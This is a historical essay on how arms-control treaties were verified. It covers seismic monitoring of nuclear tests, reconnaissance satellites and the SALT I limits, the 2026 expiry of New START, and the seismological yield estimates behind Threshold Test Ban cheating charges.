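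These factors describe how the signal changes, not whether a state could prepare such a test unnoticed. The Americans had trouble preparing one openly. They planned a 100-ton decoupled test in 1962 at a cost of $3.2 million, and by 1965 they had spent more than that without starting on the cavity.

Hans Bethe, who supported a test ban and helped to present the theory, later wrote that the Soviet delegates at the 1959 talks "seemed stunned by the theory of the big hole". They wondered why a country that wanted a treaty would pay scientists to invent ways around it. Soviet scientists first denied the effect, then accepted the theory but doubted that it would work in practice. Daley notes that American opponents of a ban could now choose the most generous assumptions about decoupling and treat any remaining possibility of cheating as decisive. Improving seismometers could not overcome this objection,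 because it would only reduce the size of the test that someone might hide.

### What Vela Uniform bought

Berkner's panel also recommended spending heavily on seismology. Before 1960 the US government had spent about $0.7 million a year on basic research in the field. The panel proposed about $18 million a year, plus $12 million in each of two years for experimental explosions. The government funded the seismology, and the Defense Department ran the work as Vela Uniform, the part of its Project Vela that dealt with underground tests. By Barth's count, government funding for seismology grew more than thirtyfold.

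The most important thing it built was the World-Wide Standard Seismograph Network, which grew to about 125 stations, most of them outside the United States. The stations had matching instruments that recorded around the clock. Seismologists had previously worked from paper records that rarely left the institution that made them, but now they could compare records of the same event from dozens of stations. The network also supplied evidence for the theory that the Earth's crust consists of moving plates. Other researchers found that seismometers in deep boreholes were five to ten times as sensitive as those at the surface.

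One of the most useful results required no new instrument. American estimates of the number of Soviet earthquakes had relied on records from only two years, 1932 and 1936. With better data, the estimate for shallow earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 fell from 100 a year to about 40, and the estimate for those above 4.0 fell from 600 to 170.

More data could also create doubt. In December 1961 the United States exploded a three-kiloton device in a New Mexico salt bed, about 350 metres down. The signal was stronger than that of the five-kiloton Nevada test, which was encouraging for monitoring. But analysts with only the seismic records would have placed the explosion about 130 kilometres deep and classed it as an earthquake. They would also have located it so far from its true position that the Soviet Union's proposed rules would not have let inspectors visit the site.

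### Three inspections or seven

In February 1960 the United States proposed a treaty based on what instruments could detect. It would ban all tests in the atmosphere and under water, and underground tests above magnitude 4.75, which Americans then equated with about 20 kilotons. In March the Soviet Union accepted the magnitude limit, provided that both sides also temporarily stopped smaller tests. It would not accept the number of inspections the United States wanted, and from then on the talks were largely about that number.

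The table follows it using the accounts of Richards and Zavales and of Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*.

| Date | American estimate of unidentified events a year in the USSR | Inspections the US wanted | Inspections the USSR offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 60–100 above magnitude 4.75 | about 20 | no figure |
| 1961 | 60–100 above magnitude 4.75 | 12–20 | 3, withdrawn in November |
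| August 1962 | 50–75 of any size, of which 10–15 above 4.75 | fewer than 12 | none |
| Late 1962 | 50–75 of any size | 8–10 | 2–3 |
| February 1963 | 50–75 of any size | 7 | 2–3 |

Vela's results clearly helped bring the American demand down. Better science thus made an agreement less burdensome, because it reduced the number of foreign visits that the Soviet Union would have had to accept. But no calculation produced the number seven. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, would reportedly have settled for six, and Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, thought five enough.

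The difference between three and seven inspections mattered. Suppose 60 unidentified events occur in a year and five of them are secret tests. Inspectors who choose events at random have about a 47 per cent chance of visiting at least one test if they make seven visits, and about a 23 per cent chance if they make three. Intelligence from other sources would improve both figures. William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, said a country would have to save one or two inspections for the end of the year, so a quota of three would leave it only one or two for the rest of the year.

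Even at the right place, however, inspectors might not have been able to identify an explosion. The Vela scientists told Congress in 1963 that inspectors would have some chance of doing so, but could not say how good a chance. Nobody had tried the methods in the field. The two governments were negotiating how many inspections to allow without knowing whether inspections would work.

A misunderstanding about the number of inspections made things worse. In October 1962 Wiesner told Yevgeny Fedorov, who had led the Soviet scientists at Geneva, that if Moscow again accepted a small number of inspections, Washington could probably lower its own demand. The American negotiator Arthur Dean also held private talks, and he said he had mentioned eight to ten inspections in them. The Soviet side understood him to have said two to four. Khrushchev later said he had persuaded his ministers to offer three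 because he believed this would settle the matter. When the Americans asked for more, he felt betrayed, and his negotiators refused to discuss how inspections would work until the West accepted his number.

Kennedy had little room to go below seven inspections. In May 1963 Senator Joseph Clark's staff counted at most 57 senators in favour of a comprehensive treaty with seven, ten short of the 67 it needed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought seven too few to deter cheating. They also objected to banning tests too small to detect, and a larger quota would not have answered that objection. Wiesner later wondered whether the Senate would have accepted a comprehensive ban with any number of inspections. Closing the gap between three inspections and seven probably would not have produced a comprehensive treaty.

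### A treaty without inspectors

On 27 May 1963 Senator Thomas Dodd, a critic of the comprehensive treaty, and thirty-three other senators introduced a resolution in favour of banning tests in the atmosphere and the oceans. It noted that the United States could already monitor these without inspections on Soviet territory. On 2 July Khrushchev said that he would accept a ban covering the atmosphere, space and the seas, and for the first time he did not also ask for a pause in underground tests. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and tried once more for a comprehensive ban. The only seismologist in the American delegation asked to meet his Soviet colleagues and was told that they were all out of town or busy. Within ten days, the three governments agreed on the Limited Test Ban Treaty. None of its five short articles mentions verification. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

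According to *Why Cyber Arms Control Is Not a Lost Cause* (*The National Interest*, 2018), the treaty covers the tests that American leaders thought they could verify with radiation sensors. The history supports this. Such sensors had been detecting Soviet tests since 1949, and the talks on a comprehensive ban collapsed without agreement on underground tests, the only ones that seemed to require inspectors.

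But better sensors do not explain why the treaty came in 1963. Eisenhower had offered a ban on "policeable" tests in April 1959, and the West proposed a draft treaty in August 1962. Khrushchev rejected both. Eleven months after rejecting the draft, he accepted a text based on it. Monitoring of the atmosphere had hardly changed in the meantime, but the politics had changed a great deal. The crisis over Soviet missiles in Cuba had brought the superpowers close to nuclear war in October 1962. Jacobson and Stein report that most analysts considered it an important cause of the change in the Soviet position, perhaps the most important. Moscow's quarrel with China was also getting worse. And both superpowers had just finished the heaviest period of testing in history, so they had less to lose by stopping.

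The treaty's limits also do not exactly match what instruments could detect. The treaty bans tests in outer space and in inland waters, although in 1962 an American panel under Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, judged that the United States would have difficulty detecting them. The panel judged that the country could monitor the atmosphere and the oceans well enough.

Invention & Technology suggests that the Soviets also wanted to stop giving away secrets through the debris from tests in the air, as they had for years. American physicists had worked out from the dust of a 1953 Soviet test that the bomb had alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel. Underground tests kept such debris out of the air. The magazine cites no Soviet document showing that this influenced the decision, but if it did, good monitoring encouraged an agreement partly by giving Moscow a reason to move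 its tests underground.

On balance, the 1963 treaty came about for political reasons, but the available instruments limited what kind of treaty was possible. Without sensors that worked from a distance, even a ban on atmospheric tests would have needed posts and inspectors inside the Soviet Union, and Khrushchev would very probably have refused them. The radiation sensors were therefore close to necessary, but they had been available for years before the signing.

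The treaty lasted and greatly reduced fallout, although France and China stayed outside it and went on testing in the atmosphere, China until 1980. The treaty did little to slow the development of nuclear weapons. The Joint Chiefs had made an extensive underground programme one of their conditions for supporting it, and over the next three decades six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

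Meanwhile seismologists solved much of the problem of telling earthquakes from explosions. In 1963 researchers at Columbia University reported that most earthquakes produce waves along the Earth's surface five to ten times as large as those from any explosion of similar strength. Analysts could now compare these with the waves that travel through the Earth's interior, a method that worked far better than looking for the first movement of the ground. By the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard the United States had asked for in 1963. But the United States went on testing underground until 1992, and states did not sign a comprehensive ban until 1996, which suggests that poor seismology was not the main obstacle.

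## Reconnaissance satellites and the limits on missiles

While diplomats argued over earthquakes, the United States learned to count Soviet missile launchers from orbit. In 1964 President Johnson proposed that the superpowers freeze their missile forces, but the talks failed. In 1972 the two rivals signed the SALT I (Strategic Arms Limitation Talks) agreements, which limited missile launchers and missile defences without using inspectors. Satellites made such agreements possible, but they had already been taking pictures for more than three years when Johnson proposed the freeze, so they only partly explain the success in 1972.

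### How Corona worked

Corona, the first American programme to photograph the Soviet Union from space, began in February 1958 under the cover of a scientific project called Discoverer. *CORONA*, a history from the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, lists twelve failed missions and a test flight without film. The satellite launched on 18 August 1960 then returned 3,000 feet of film showing 1.65 million square miles of Soviet territory. That was about a fifth of the country, and more than American U-2 spy planes had photographed in four years of flights.

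The satellites flew close to the poles. Because the Earth turned beneath them, each pass crossed a new strip of ground, and over several days they covered most of the Soviet Union. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Corona Comes in From the Cold*, the camera swept through 70 degrees from side to side as the satellite moved forward. The average picture covered about 10 miles by 120, according to the NRO. The lens had a focal length of 61 centimetres, so from a height of 160 kilometres an object ten metres across appeared about 0.04 millimetres wide on the film.

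The scientists who advised Eisenhower doubted that anyone could yet send so much detail to the ground by radio. The satellite therefore wound its exposed film into a capsule, which dropped through the atmosphere and opened a parachute, and an aircraft caught it in mid-air. The pictures were sharp but arrived late. *Cold War in Space* (Muszyński-Sulima, 2023) suggests that Corona could have revealed the 24-hour preparations for launching an early Soviet missile in time for Washington to react. That seems doubtful, since the film first had to be recovered and developed. The delay hardly mattered for counting structures that stood for years.

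Ground resolution is the size of the smallest object that shows up in a picture. It was about 40 feet (12 metres) for Corona's first camera, 10 feet for the next two models and 5 to 7 feet for the last. Missions also grew longer, and by the end of the programme in 1972 a satellite could stay up for 19 days and photograph 8.4 million square nautical miles, more than the area of the Soviet Union. Hexagon, a satellite the size of a school bus that first flew in 1971, covered huge areas at a resolution of 1 to 3 feet, according to Space from Space's *Satellite Reconnaissance During the Cold War*. None of these cameras could photograph through cloud, so a Corona satellite sent to photograph Cuba in September 1962 returned nothing useful about the island.

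### What a photograph could count

An intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM, can carry a nuclear warhead from one superpower to the other. In the 1960s both sides began to keep most of theirs in silos, reinforced shafts in the ground. Building a silo takes a year or more and involves excavations, new roads and a security fence. Even a satellite that passes only every few weeks will therefore detect the construction, though the missile itself may be easy to hide.

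*Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (State Department, September 1961), an American intelligence estimate, reports that installations at Soviet test ranges closely resembled the operational sites. Once analysts had studied the test range, they could recognize the same layout elsewhere. The Soviets had built the sites in woods, which hid them from people on the ground but not from a camera overhead.

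Missile submarines were longer than a football pitch. Shipyards assembled them under a roof but had to bring them outside to fit and test them. The radars that guide a missile defence were larger still and took years to build. A missile defence is of little use without these radars, so a country that watches for new ones gets an early warning that its rival is building a defence.

Satellites could not count warheads. Warheads are small enough to move in a lorry, and once in place they sit under the nose cone of a missile inside a closed silo. From above, the silo looks the same whether its missile carries one warhead or ten.

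### The end of the missile gap

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The intelligence agencies disagreed about how far ahead it was. According to *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), in 1960 the CIA had expected the Soviet Union to have 150 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961, while the Army and Navy had expected 50 and the Air Force 200. Their forecasts for mid-1963 ranged from 200 to 700.

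The September 1961 estimate cut the figure for current Soviet ICBM launchers to between 10 and 25. The cut came thirteen months after the first successful Corona flight, though Muszyński-Sulima puts it at one month. One flight had not been enough, but by then analysts thought they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. They had found five confirmed or possible ICBM complexes, two of them in places nobody had suspected, while many suspected places had turned out to be empty. The same estimate put Soviet medium-range missiles, which could reach Europe but not America, at 250 to 300 launchers, about as many as before but with more confidence.

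The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented and stuck to his estimate of about 50 ICBM launchers. The new pictures didn't rule this out, because nearly half of the likely areas were still poorly covered. Further missions closed the gap in coverage, and in 1967 President Johnson said of space photography that "tonight we know how many missiles the enemy has".

Knowing how many missiles the Soviet Union had did not stop the American build-up. Muszyński-Sulima argues that Corona's pictures slowed the arms race by persuading Congress that lower military spending was safe, and military spending fell as a share of the economy from about 1962 to 1965. But by the article's figures, the United States increased its ICBMs from 860 in 1964 to 935 in 1965, when it already had several times as many as the Soviet Union. The number of bombers fell over the same period, perhaps as much because missiles were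 replacing them as because of satellites.

Photographs also could not show what Moscow would do next. In 1964 the CIA judged that the Soviet Union was not trying to match the American arsenal, because it knew that the United States would notice and respond. Over the next eight years the Soviet Union built more than a thousand ICBM launchers, and the satellites counted them well. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* concedes that the agencies' projections in the 1960s underestimated the sacrifices Soviet leaders would make to catch up.

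### How Moscow came to accept satellites

In 1955 Eisenhower had proposed that each superpower give the other plans of its military installations and allow it to photograph them from aircraft. Khrushchev rejected this "Open Skies" plan because he saw it as a licence to spy. American U-2 planes then flew over the Soviet Union without permission until 1 May 1960, when a Soviet missile shot one down, causing a diplomatic crisis.

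Satellites met less resistance, partly because the Soviet Union had set a precedent in 1957, when it flew Sputnik, the first satellite, over the United States several times without asking for American consent. Soviet diplomats still argued in the early 1960s that spying from orbit was illegal. They dropped the complaint in 1963, around the time the Soviet Union's own Zenit satellites began photographing American bases regularly, which gave Moscow a reason to protect the practice.

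Secrecy made it easier for both sides to accept reconnaissance satellites. From 1962 the United Nations kept a register of satellite launches, but a government did not have to reveal what a satellite was for. Neither side had to admit to its public that the enemy was photographing its territory. Tolerating satellites also required far less of Moscow than admitting inspectors, because it did not have to sign anything or let anyone into its sites.

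### The freeze of 1964 and SALT I

In January 1964 Johnson proposed that both countries freeze their numbers of ICBMs, medium-range missiles, bombers and missile defences. The United States wanted extensive inspections to check this, and the Soviet Union refused them. Eight years later they agreed on limits that each checked from outside the other's territory. Coe and Vaynman use this contrast as evidence that satellites changed what states could agree to, and it is among the best there is. The table lists the main differences, using their account, Muszyński-Sulima's figures for 1964 and an American estimate of Soviet forces in October 1972 published by The Black Vault.

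| | Freeze proposal, 1964 | SALT I, 1972 |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive weapons covered | ICBMs, medium-range missiles, bombers | Launchers for ICBMs and submarine missiles |
| Checking that Washington asked for | Extensive inspections | Satellites and other remote monitoring |
| Soviet ICBMs | about 200 | 1,527 launchers |
| American ICBMs | more than 800 | 1,054 launchers |
| Result | No agreement | Agreement |

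Coe and Vaynman note that the freeze would have limited missiles, which satellites could not reliably count. SALT I instead limited the silos and submarine launch tubes that satellites could reliably count. Once the United States became confident in its satellites, it also stopped demanding inspections, which removed the main Soviet objection.

The timing fits this explanation less well. Coe and Vaynman's appendix dates SALT I to 1979, the year of SALT II, and names the launch of American spy satellites as what changed between the freeze proposal and SALT I. But Corona had returned its first film in 1960, and Moscow had stopped protesting in 1963, so both conditions were in place when Johnson made his offer. The pictures did become better and more regular afterwards. For example, every Corona mission from 1966 to 1972 succeeded, whereas early ones had often failed. Hexagon first flew more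 than a year after the talks began, too late to have brought them about.

The two proposals were also less alike than the comparison requires. Coe and Vaynman write that the proposals differed only in how they would be checked and in whether they limited missiles or launchers. But by their own description, the freeze also covered bombers and medium-range missiles, which SALT I left out. Analysts had been counting bombers on Soviet airfields since the U-2 flights of the 1950s, so poor visibility cannot explain why SALT I omitted them.

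There is also some doubt about how much Washington wanted the freeze. American officials worried that inspectors who checked re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere, would learn secrets about American ones. A senior official later said that inspection "was really no more acceptable to the Americans than to the Russians" (quoted by Coe and Vaynman from the journalist John Newhouse). Coe and Vaynman also note that Washington sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted itself, confident that Moscow would refuse and take the blame. If the freeze was partly such an offer, we can learn little about satellites from its failure.

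Soviet parity is the strongest rival explanation. In 1964 a freeze would have locked in an American lead of about four to one in ICBMs, and Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in a footnote that Moscow also objected to this. Better American cameras could not have made those numbers acceptable to Moscow. By 1972 the Soviet Union had more ICBM launchers than the United States, so a freeze protected its gains. A freeze now also appealed to Washington, which had stopped adding launchers in 1967 while the Soviet total was still climbing.

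Better relations between the superpowers, known as détente, affected the timing. The two governments agreed in the summer of 1968 to begin talks, but Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia in August and the talks did not start until November 1969. The monitoring technology was ready throughout the delay. The Soviet quarrel with China, which led to border fighting in 1969, and President Nixon's visit to Beijing in February 1972 gave Moscow further reasons to want an understanding with Washington.

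Cost is a weaker explanation for the limits on launchers, because the arms race was already extremely expensive in 1964. Coe and Vaynman cite an estimate that the United States spent at least $5.5 trillion on nuclear weapons during the Cold War, in 1996 prices. But cost probably mattered a good deal for missile defences. By the late 1960s both countries faced the prospect of buying large defensive systems that the other could overwhelm by adding cheaper warheads.

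Parity therefore best explains why Moscow was willing to stop, and détente helps explain when. Satellites explain why the agreement needed no inspectors and why it limited launchers. Without them, Washington would probably have kept demanding inspections, and Moscow did not accept intrusive inspections of missiles until the INF Treaty of 1987. Like the radiation sensors of 1963, the satellites were close to necessary, but they had been in orbit for years before politics allowed a treaty to rely on them.

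### The clause that protected the satellites

SALT I consisted of two agreements, both signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Interim Agreement froze launchers for five years. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which had no end date, limited defences against missiles. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, it allowed each country two sites at least 1,300 kilometres apart, with no more than 100 interceptors at each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. Any new early-warning radar had to be on the country's border and face outward, where it would be poorly placed to guide interceptors over the interior.

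All these rules concern things that are large and slow to build. Satellite images can show how many interceptor launchers are at a site and which way a radar faces.

Under Article XII, each party would monitor the other remotely, using its own national technical means. Each undertook "not to interfere with the national technical means of verification" of the other, according to the text published by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library. The parties also promised not to impede verification by deliberate concealment, though they did not have to change their existing construction practices. A country could keep assembling submarines under an existing shipyard roof, for example, but could not start covering silos to hide them. The Interim Agreement contained the same promises.

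The clause never mentions satellites. Richard Helms, who headed the CIA, explained the wording to American officers: "There will be no misunderstanding between Washington and Moscow what is meant." The vague phrase allowed both governments to legalize each other's satellites without admitting to their own. But the administration had to defend the agreements to the American public without describing the instruments it relied on, and President Carter did not openly acknowledge photography from space until 1978.

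Article XII changed little about what the satellites could see, but it removed the risk that a rival would blind them or cover its silos. It also made such behaviour evidence, so a large new tarpaulin over a missile site was itself grounds for a complaint under the treaty. According to NTI, the parties set up a Standing Consultative Commission to discuss unclear cases.

The most serious case came in 1983, when American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, far from any border that it faced. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space. They admitted only in 1989 that it broke the treaty, and then agreed to dismantle it. The satellites found the violation before the radar was working, but correcting it took six years and a new leadership in Moscow. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew to build the defences that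 the treaty prohibited.

Negotiators later went further and made monitoring easier without better cameras, by asking for weapons that were easier to tell apart. SALT II required some aircraft and missiles to have visible external differences related to their function. For example, a bomber equipped for long-range cruise missiles had to look different from one that wasn't.

### Limited launchers and unlimited warheads

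SALT I counted launchers, so it did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. In 1970 the United States had begun to deploy missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), warheads that could each strike a different target. The Minuteman III carried three warheads and used the same kind of silo that had held a single-warhead missile. The Soviet Union began deploying MIRVs in the mid-1970s. By the mid-1980s each superpower had about 10,000 strategic warheads, several times as many as it had launchers.

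This was partly a case of states limiting what they could see and competing in what they could not, since a satellite could not look under a nose cone. But they could also have restrained MIRVs by banning flight tests. A country has to test such a missile in flight before it can trust it, and the other side can watch the test from outside the country with radars and other sensors. A test ban would therefore have been much easier to check than a ban on the warheads themselves.

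In 1970 the United States proposed a ban on MIRVs that covered testing, but it also asked for on-site inspections that it could expect Moscow to reject. The Soviet Union proposed to ban production and deployment but not testing, which would have let it catch up with American technology and left the United States with no good way to verify the ban. Neither government tried very hard to bridge the difference, because the United States wanted to keep its lead and the Soviet Union did not want to be shut out. The difficulty of verifying a ban also gave both a respectable reason not to limit MIRVs.

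SALT II later dealt with part of the problem by changing the counting rule. If a country had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying them, so nobody needed to look inside a silo. The two sides could have agreed on such a rule in 1972, because the instruments that made it possible already existed, but they did not.

### Photographs as target lists

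A satellite photograph clear enough to count missile silos also shows where they are. Before Corona, American planners had maps of some Soviet regions that dated from the time of the tsars. Satellites gave them the positions of missile sites, airfields and command posts, which they used to plan attacks as well as to check agreements. According to a 1963 paper for the US arms control agency, the main Soviet worry about inspectors was that the information they gathered might help the Americans prepare a strike on Soviet missiles.

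Satellites supplied much of the same information whether or not Moscow signed an agreement, so this surveillance gave it little reason to refuse one. By signing, it gave up little more than the right to hide things deliberately.

Satellites had a more mixed effect on the stability of the balance. Silos were the easiest sites to count, but they were also the easiest to hit. Accurate maps and accurate MIRVs together made them vulnerable, because one attacking missile might destroy several missiles on the ground. One answer was to put missiles on vehicles, which protected them from attack but also made them much harder for satellites to count.

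### Satellites and the risk of war

Most of the evidence about satellites comes from two countries. Early and Gartzke (2021), in *Spying from Space*, looked for a wider pattern. Using data on pairs of states from 1950 to 2010, they examined whether pairs in which at least one state had reconnaissance satellites were more or less likely than other pairs to have militarized disputes that killed many people. A militarized dispute is a confrontation in which states threaten or use force.

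Such disputes were significantly less likely if either the potential attacker or the potential target had satellites, and especially if both did. In a summary for the Lowy Institute, Early and Gartzke report that the result held after they accounted for national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries. They think this is because satellites make surprise attacks harder. Unlike an ordinary spy, a satellite still works when the enemy knows about it, and an attacker who expects to be seen gathering an army may decide not to attack.

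The pattern is weak evidence that satellites caused the peace. States do not acquire satellites at random, and some may buy them because they are already rich and secure. The United States, the Soviet Union, China, France and Israel were among the first to have them, and all five already had nuclear weapons, which are an obvious alternative reason for other states to be careful. Statistical controls can separate the effects of satellites and nuclear weapons only if enough states have one without the other. There are few pairs in which both states have satellites, and very bloody disputes are rare even among other pairs.

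Gartzke and Early applied their argument to Ukraine in January 2022, while Russian troops were gathering around the country. In an article for Good Authority, they wrote that satellites had deprived Moscow of surprise and that the size of the invasion it would now need "could give Putin pause". Russia invaded the next month, after pictures of the buildup had been seen around the world. One war does not refute a claim about probabilities, but the invasion shows that a state may attack even after others have seen it preparing. Gartzke and Early later stressed that satellite images were helping Ukrainian soldiers prepare for Russian attacks.

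Even a firm result would be only indirect evidence about arms control, because the study measures disputes. Two rivals can avoid war for decades without agreeing to limit their weapons.

### The end of New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Satellites could do much of the monitoring of missiles and bombers. To check warheads, the treaty allowed up to 18 inspections a year, in which inspectors could choose a missile and count the objects under its nose cone. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the numerical limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, after the one extension its terms allowed.

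The monitoring equipment was far better than in 1972. In a 2018 report cited by Wilson (2021), the US Air Force counted 666 reconnaissance and remote-sensing satellites belonging to 38 countries. Private customers could by then buy pictures with a resolution of about 30 centimetres, some forty times finer than Corona's first. Yet Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, wrote that the United States and Russia had no limit on their long-range nuclear forces for the first time in decades. The two countries' promise in New START not to interfere with each other's satellites lapsed along with the limits.

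Satellites still cannot count the warheads inside a missile, so better ones could not have replaced the inspections. They could have supported a simpler limit on launchers, like the one of 1972, but the two governments did not adopt that either. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reports that Moscow had offered to keep the treaty's main provisions for a time, and that Washington preferred to seek a better agreement that included China. Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, quoted in Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026), blamed American readiness to use a "breakaway nuclear capability". He presumably meant stored warheads that the United States could load onto its existing missiles. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, and the complaint leaves out Russia's own suspension of the treaty. Neither article cites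 poor detection of launchers as the obstacle.

Very little has taken the treaty's place. In February Lewis and Stein mentioned a reported handshake understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months while the two countries discussed a future agreement. The six months ended in August, when a source told Kommersant that there was no dialogue on the subject. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

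In November the American ambassador to NATO said that a new treaty with all the nuclear powers was possible (RIA Novosti, *В США допустили появление нового договора об ограничении вооружений*, 2026). Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen the same month. They agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks and repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war, according to Blinova (*Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, Sputnik, 2026). Their declaration set no new limits on launchers or warheads for satellites to check.

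## Measuring explosions and missiles, 1974 to 1992

Satellites could count launchers, but two later treaties required measurements that photographs could not provide. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited the size of underground nuclear tests, so each superpower had to measure the other's explosions. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned one class of missile, so inspectors had to tell a banned missile from a permitted one inside a closed canister. Seismologists could measure the explosions fairly well from the start, yet the United States took 16 years to ratify the test ban treaty. Engineers were still working on a sensor for the INF Treaty when the two leaders signed it.

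### The 150-kiloton limit

President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 3 July 1974. According to van der Vink and Paine's *The Politics of Verification* (1993), they had failed to agree on strategic weapons and wanted something to show for their summit. The treaty barred both countries from underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons, more than ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. A companion treaty in 1976 applied the same limit to single explosions for civil engineering, such as digging canals.

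Seismology had little to do with the choice of a 150-kiloton limit. The head of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 when he arrived in Moscow. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, then raised the figure because the defense secretary insisted on at least 150. Stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of these limits. Van der Vink and Paine think the Americans chose the highest because it interfered least with their weapons programme. It also removed a possible Soviet advantage, since large explosions in Nevada damaged buildings in Las Vegas, while the Soviet Union could test on a remote Arctic island.

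Both countries could test larger warheads until the limit took effect at the end of March 1976. The Senate did not approve either treaty, but both governments said they would respect the limit. American officials therefore had to judge Soviet compliance before the treaty's provisions for exchanging data were in force.

### From magnitude to yield

To estimate a yield, seismologists start with P waves, which squeeze and stretch the rock as they travel through the Earth and arrive before other waves. They calculate the magnitude, m, from the recording at each station:

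m = log(A/T) + C

A is the size of the largest swing in the first few seconds, in millionths of a millimetre. T is the time one swing takes, in seconds, and C corrects for distance. Seismologists then average the results from many stations.

To turn the magnitude into a yield, they need past explosions of known size. American seismologists had these mainly from Nevada and from French tests in the Sahara. The government kept its own formula secret, but Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, gave one for the larger Nevada explosions, with the yield Y in kilotons:

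log Y = 1.25m − 4.95

By this formula, a 150-kiloton test in Nevada has a magnitude of about 5.7.

### Why Soviet tests looked too large

The rock deep beneath Nevada is unusually hot and perhaps partly molten, so it absorbs much of the energy of P waves. The main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold rock that transmits them well. The same bomb therefore produces a larger magnitude at Semipalatinsk than in Nevada. Seismologists call the difference the bias, and most careful estimates are between 0.35 and 0.45 magnitude units.

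Suppose the bias is 0.4. A 150-kiloton Soviet test then has a magnitude of 5.7 + 0.4, or 6.1. If an analyst puts 6.1 into the Nevada formula, log Y comes to 2.675 and the yield to about 470 kilotons, so a legal test appears to be about three times the limit. The analyst has to subtract the bias first, and the estimated yield depends heavily on the value used for it.

| Correction subtracted from a magnitude of 6.1 | Estimated yield (kilotons) |
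|---|---|
| 0 | 473 |
| 0.2 | 266 |
| 0.35 | 173 |
| 0.4 | 150 |
| 0.45 | 130 |

The United States had seen this problem in one of its own tests. In 1965 it exploded an 80-kiloton device on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

Seismologists could estimate the bias at Semipalatinsk without help from Moscow. One method used surface waves, which mostly bypass the hot rock. For 33 Soviet explosions, the uncorrected P-wave formula gave yields three to four times as large as the surface waves did. Another method used travel times, because hot rock slows P waves as well as weakening them. Evernden and Marsh report that this gave a bias of 0.45. A third method, which compared how much of the high-frequency signal survived, gave 0.35. Each method had its own weaknesses, such as the distortion of surface waves when an explosion releases stress already stored in the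 rock, but it is unlikely that all three were wrong in the same direction by accident.

Soviet weapons provided another check on the correction. American intelligence believed, from non-seismic evidence, that several new Soviet missiles carried warheads of 300 to 600 kilotons. With a correction of 0.2, the estimated yields of five large Soviet tests from before 1976 were 600 to 800 kilotons, which matched no known warhead. With a correction of 0.35, they were 400 to 500 kilotons, within the range believed for the new warheads.

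### The charges of cheating

As soon as the limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force unit that monitored foreign tests began reporting Soviet explosions well above 150 kilotons. President Carter's administration protested in private, and Moscow rejected the accusation. In 1977 the unit's scientific advisers unanimously agreed that it needed to correct for the bias, but they recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to make sure it didn't underestimate Soviet tests. Evernden and Marsh give the official value as 0.2 and blame "bureaucratic fiat" rather than scientific caution.

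With a correction of 0.2, the 150-kiloton test in the example still looks like 266 kilotons. The choice was meant to catch every violation, but it predictably made legal tests near the limit look like violations too.

The Reagan administration formally charged that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. It could point to a rise in the largest magnitudes at Semipalatinsk, from about 5.8 to 6.2 within a few years of the limit taking effect. Critics concluded that the Soviet Union had first tested up to the limit and then gone beyond it. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, mentions a more innocent possibility, that Moscow may have moved its larger tests to Semipalatinsk from the Arctic.

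The same study found that, with a correction below 0.35, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had best estimates above 150 kilotons. But about as many American tests did when analysts applied the same methods. One would expect this if both countries tested up to the limit, since about half of all measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion will come out too high. Statisticians at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory also concluded that the Soviet pattern was consistent with a 150-kiloton limit.

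Some doubt remained about the biggest explosions. Using a correction of 0.35, the seismologist Lynn Sykes and colleagues calculated an average of about 150 kilotons for the six largest at Semipalatinsk. Evernden and Marsh used a larger correction, 0.45, but still got about 175 kilotons for the five largest because the rest of their formula differed. Evernden and Marsh suspected small errors in the formula or unusual rock rather than cheating, and thought the Soviet Union would have gained no technical advantage from testing at 175 kilotons instead of 150. Their explanation is plausible, but they could not prove it from outside the country.

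### What "a factor of two" meant

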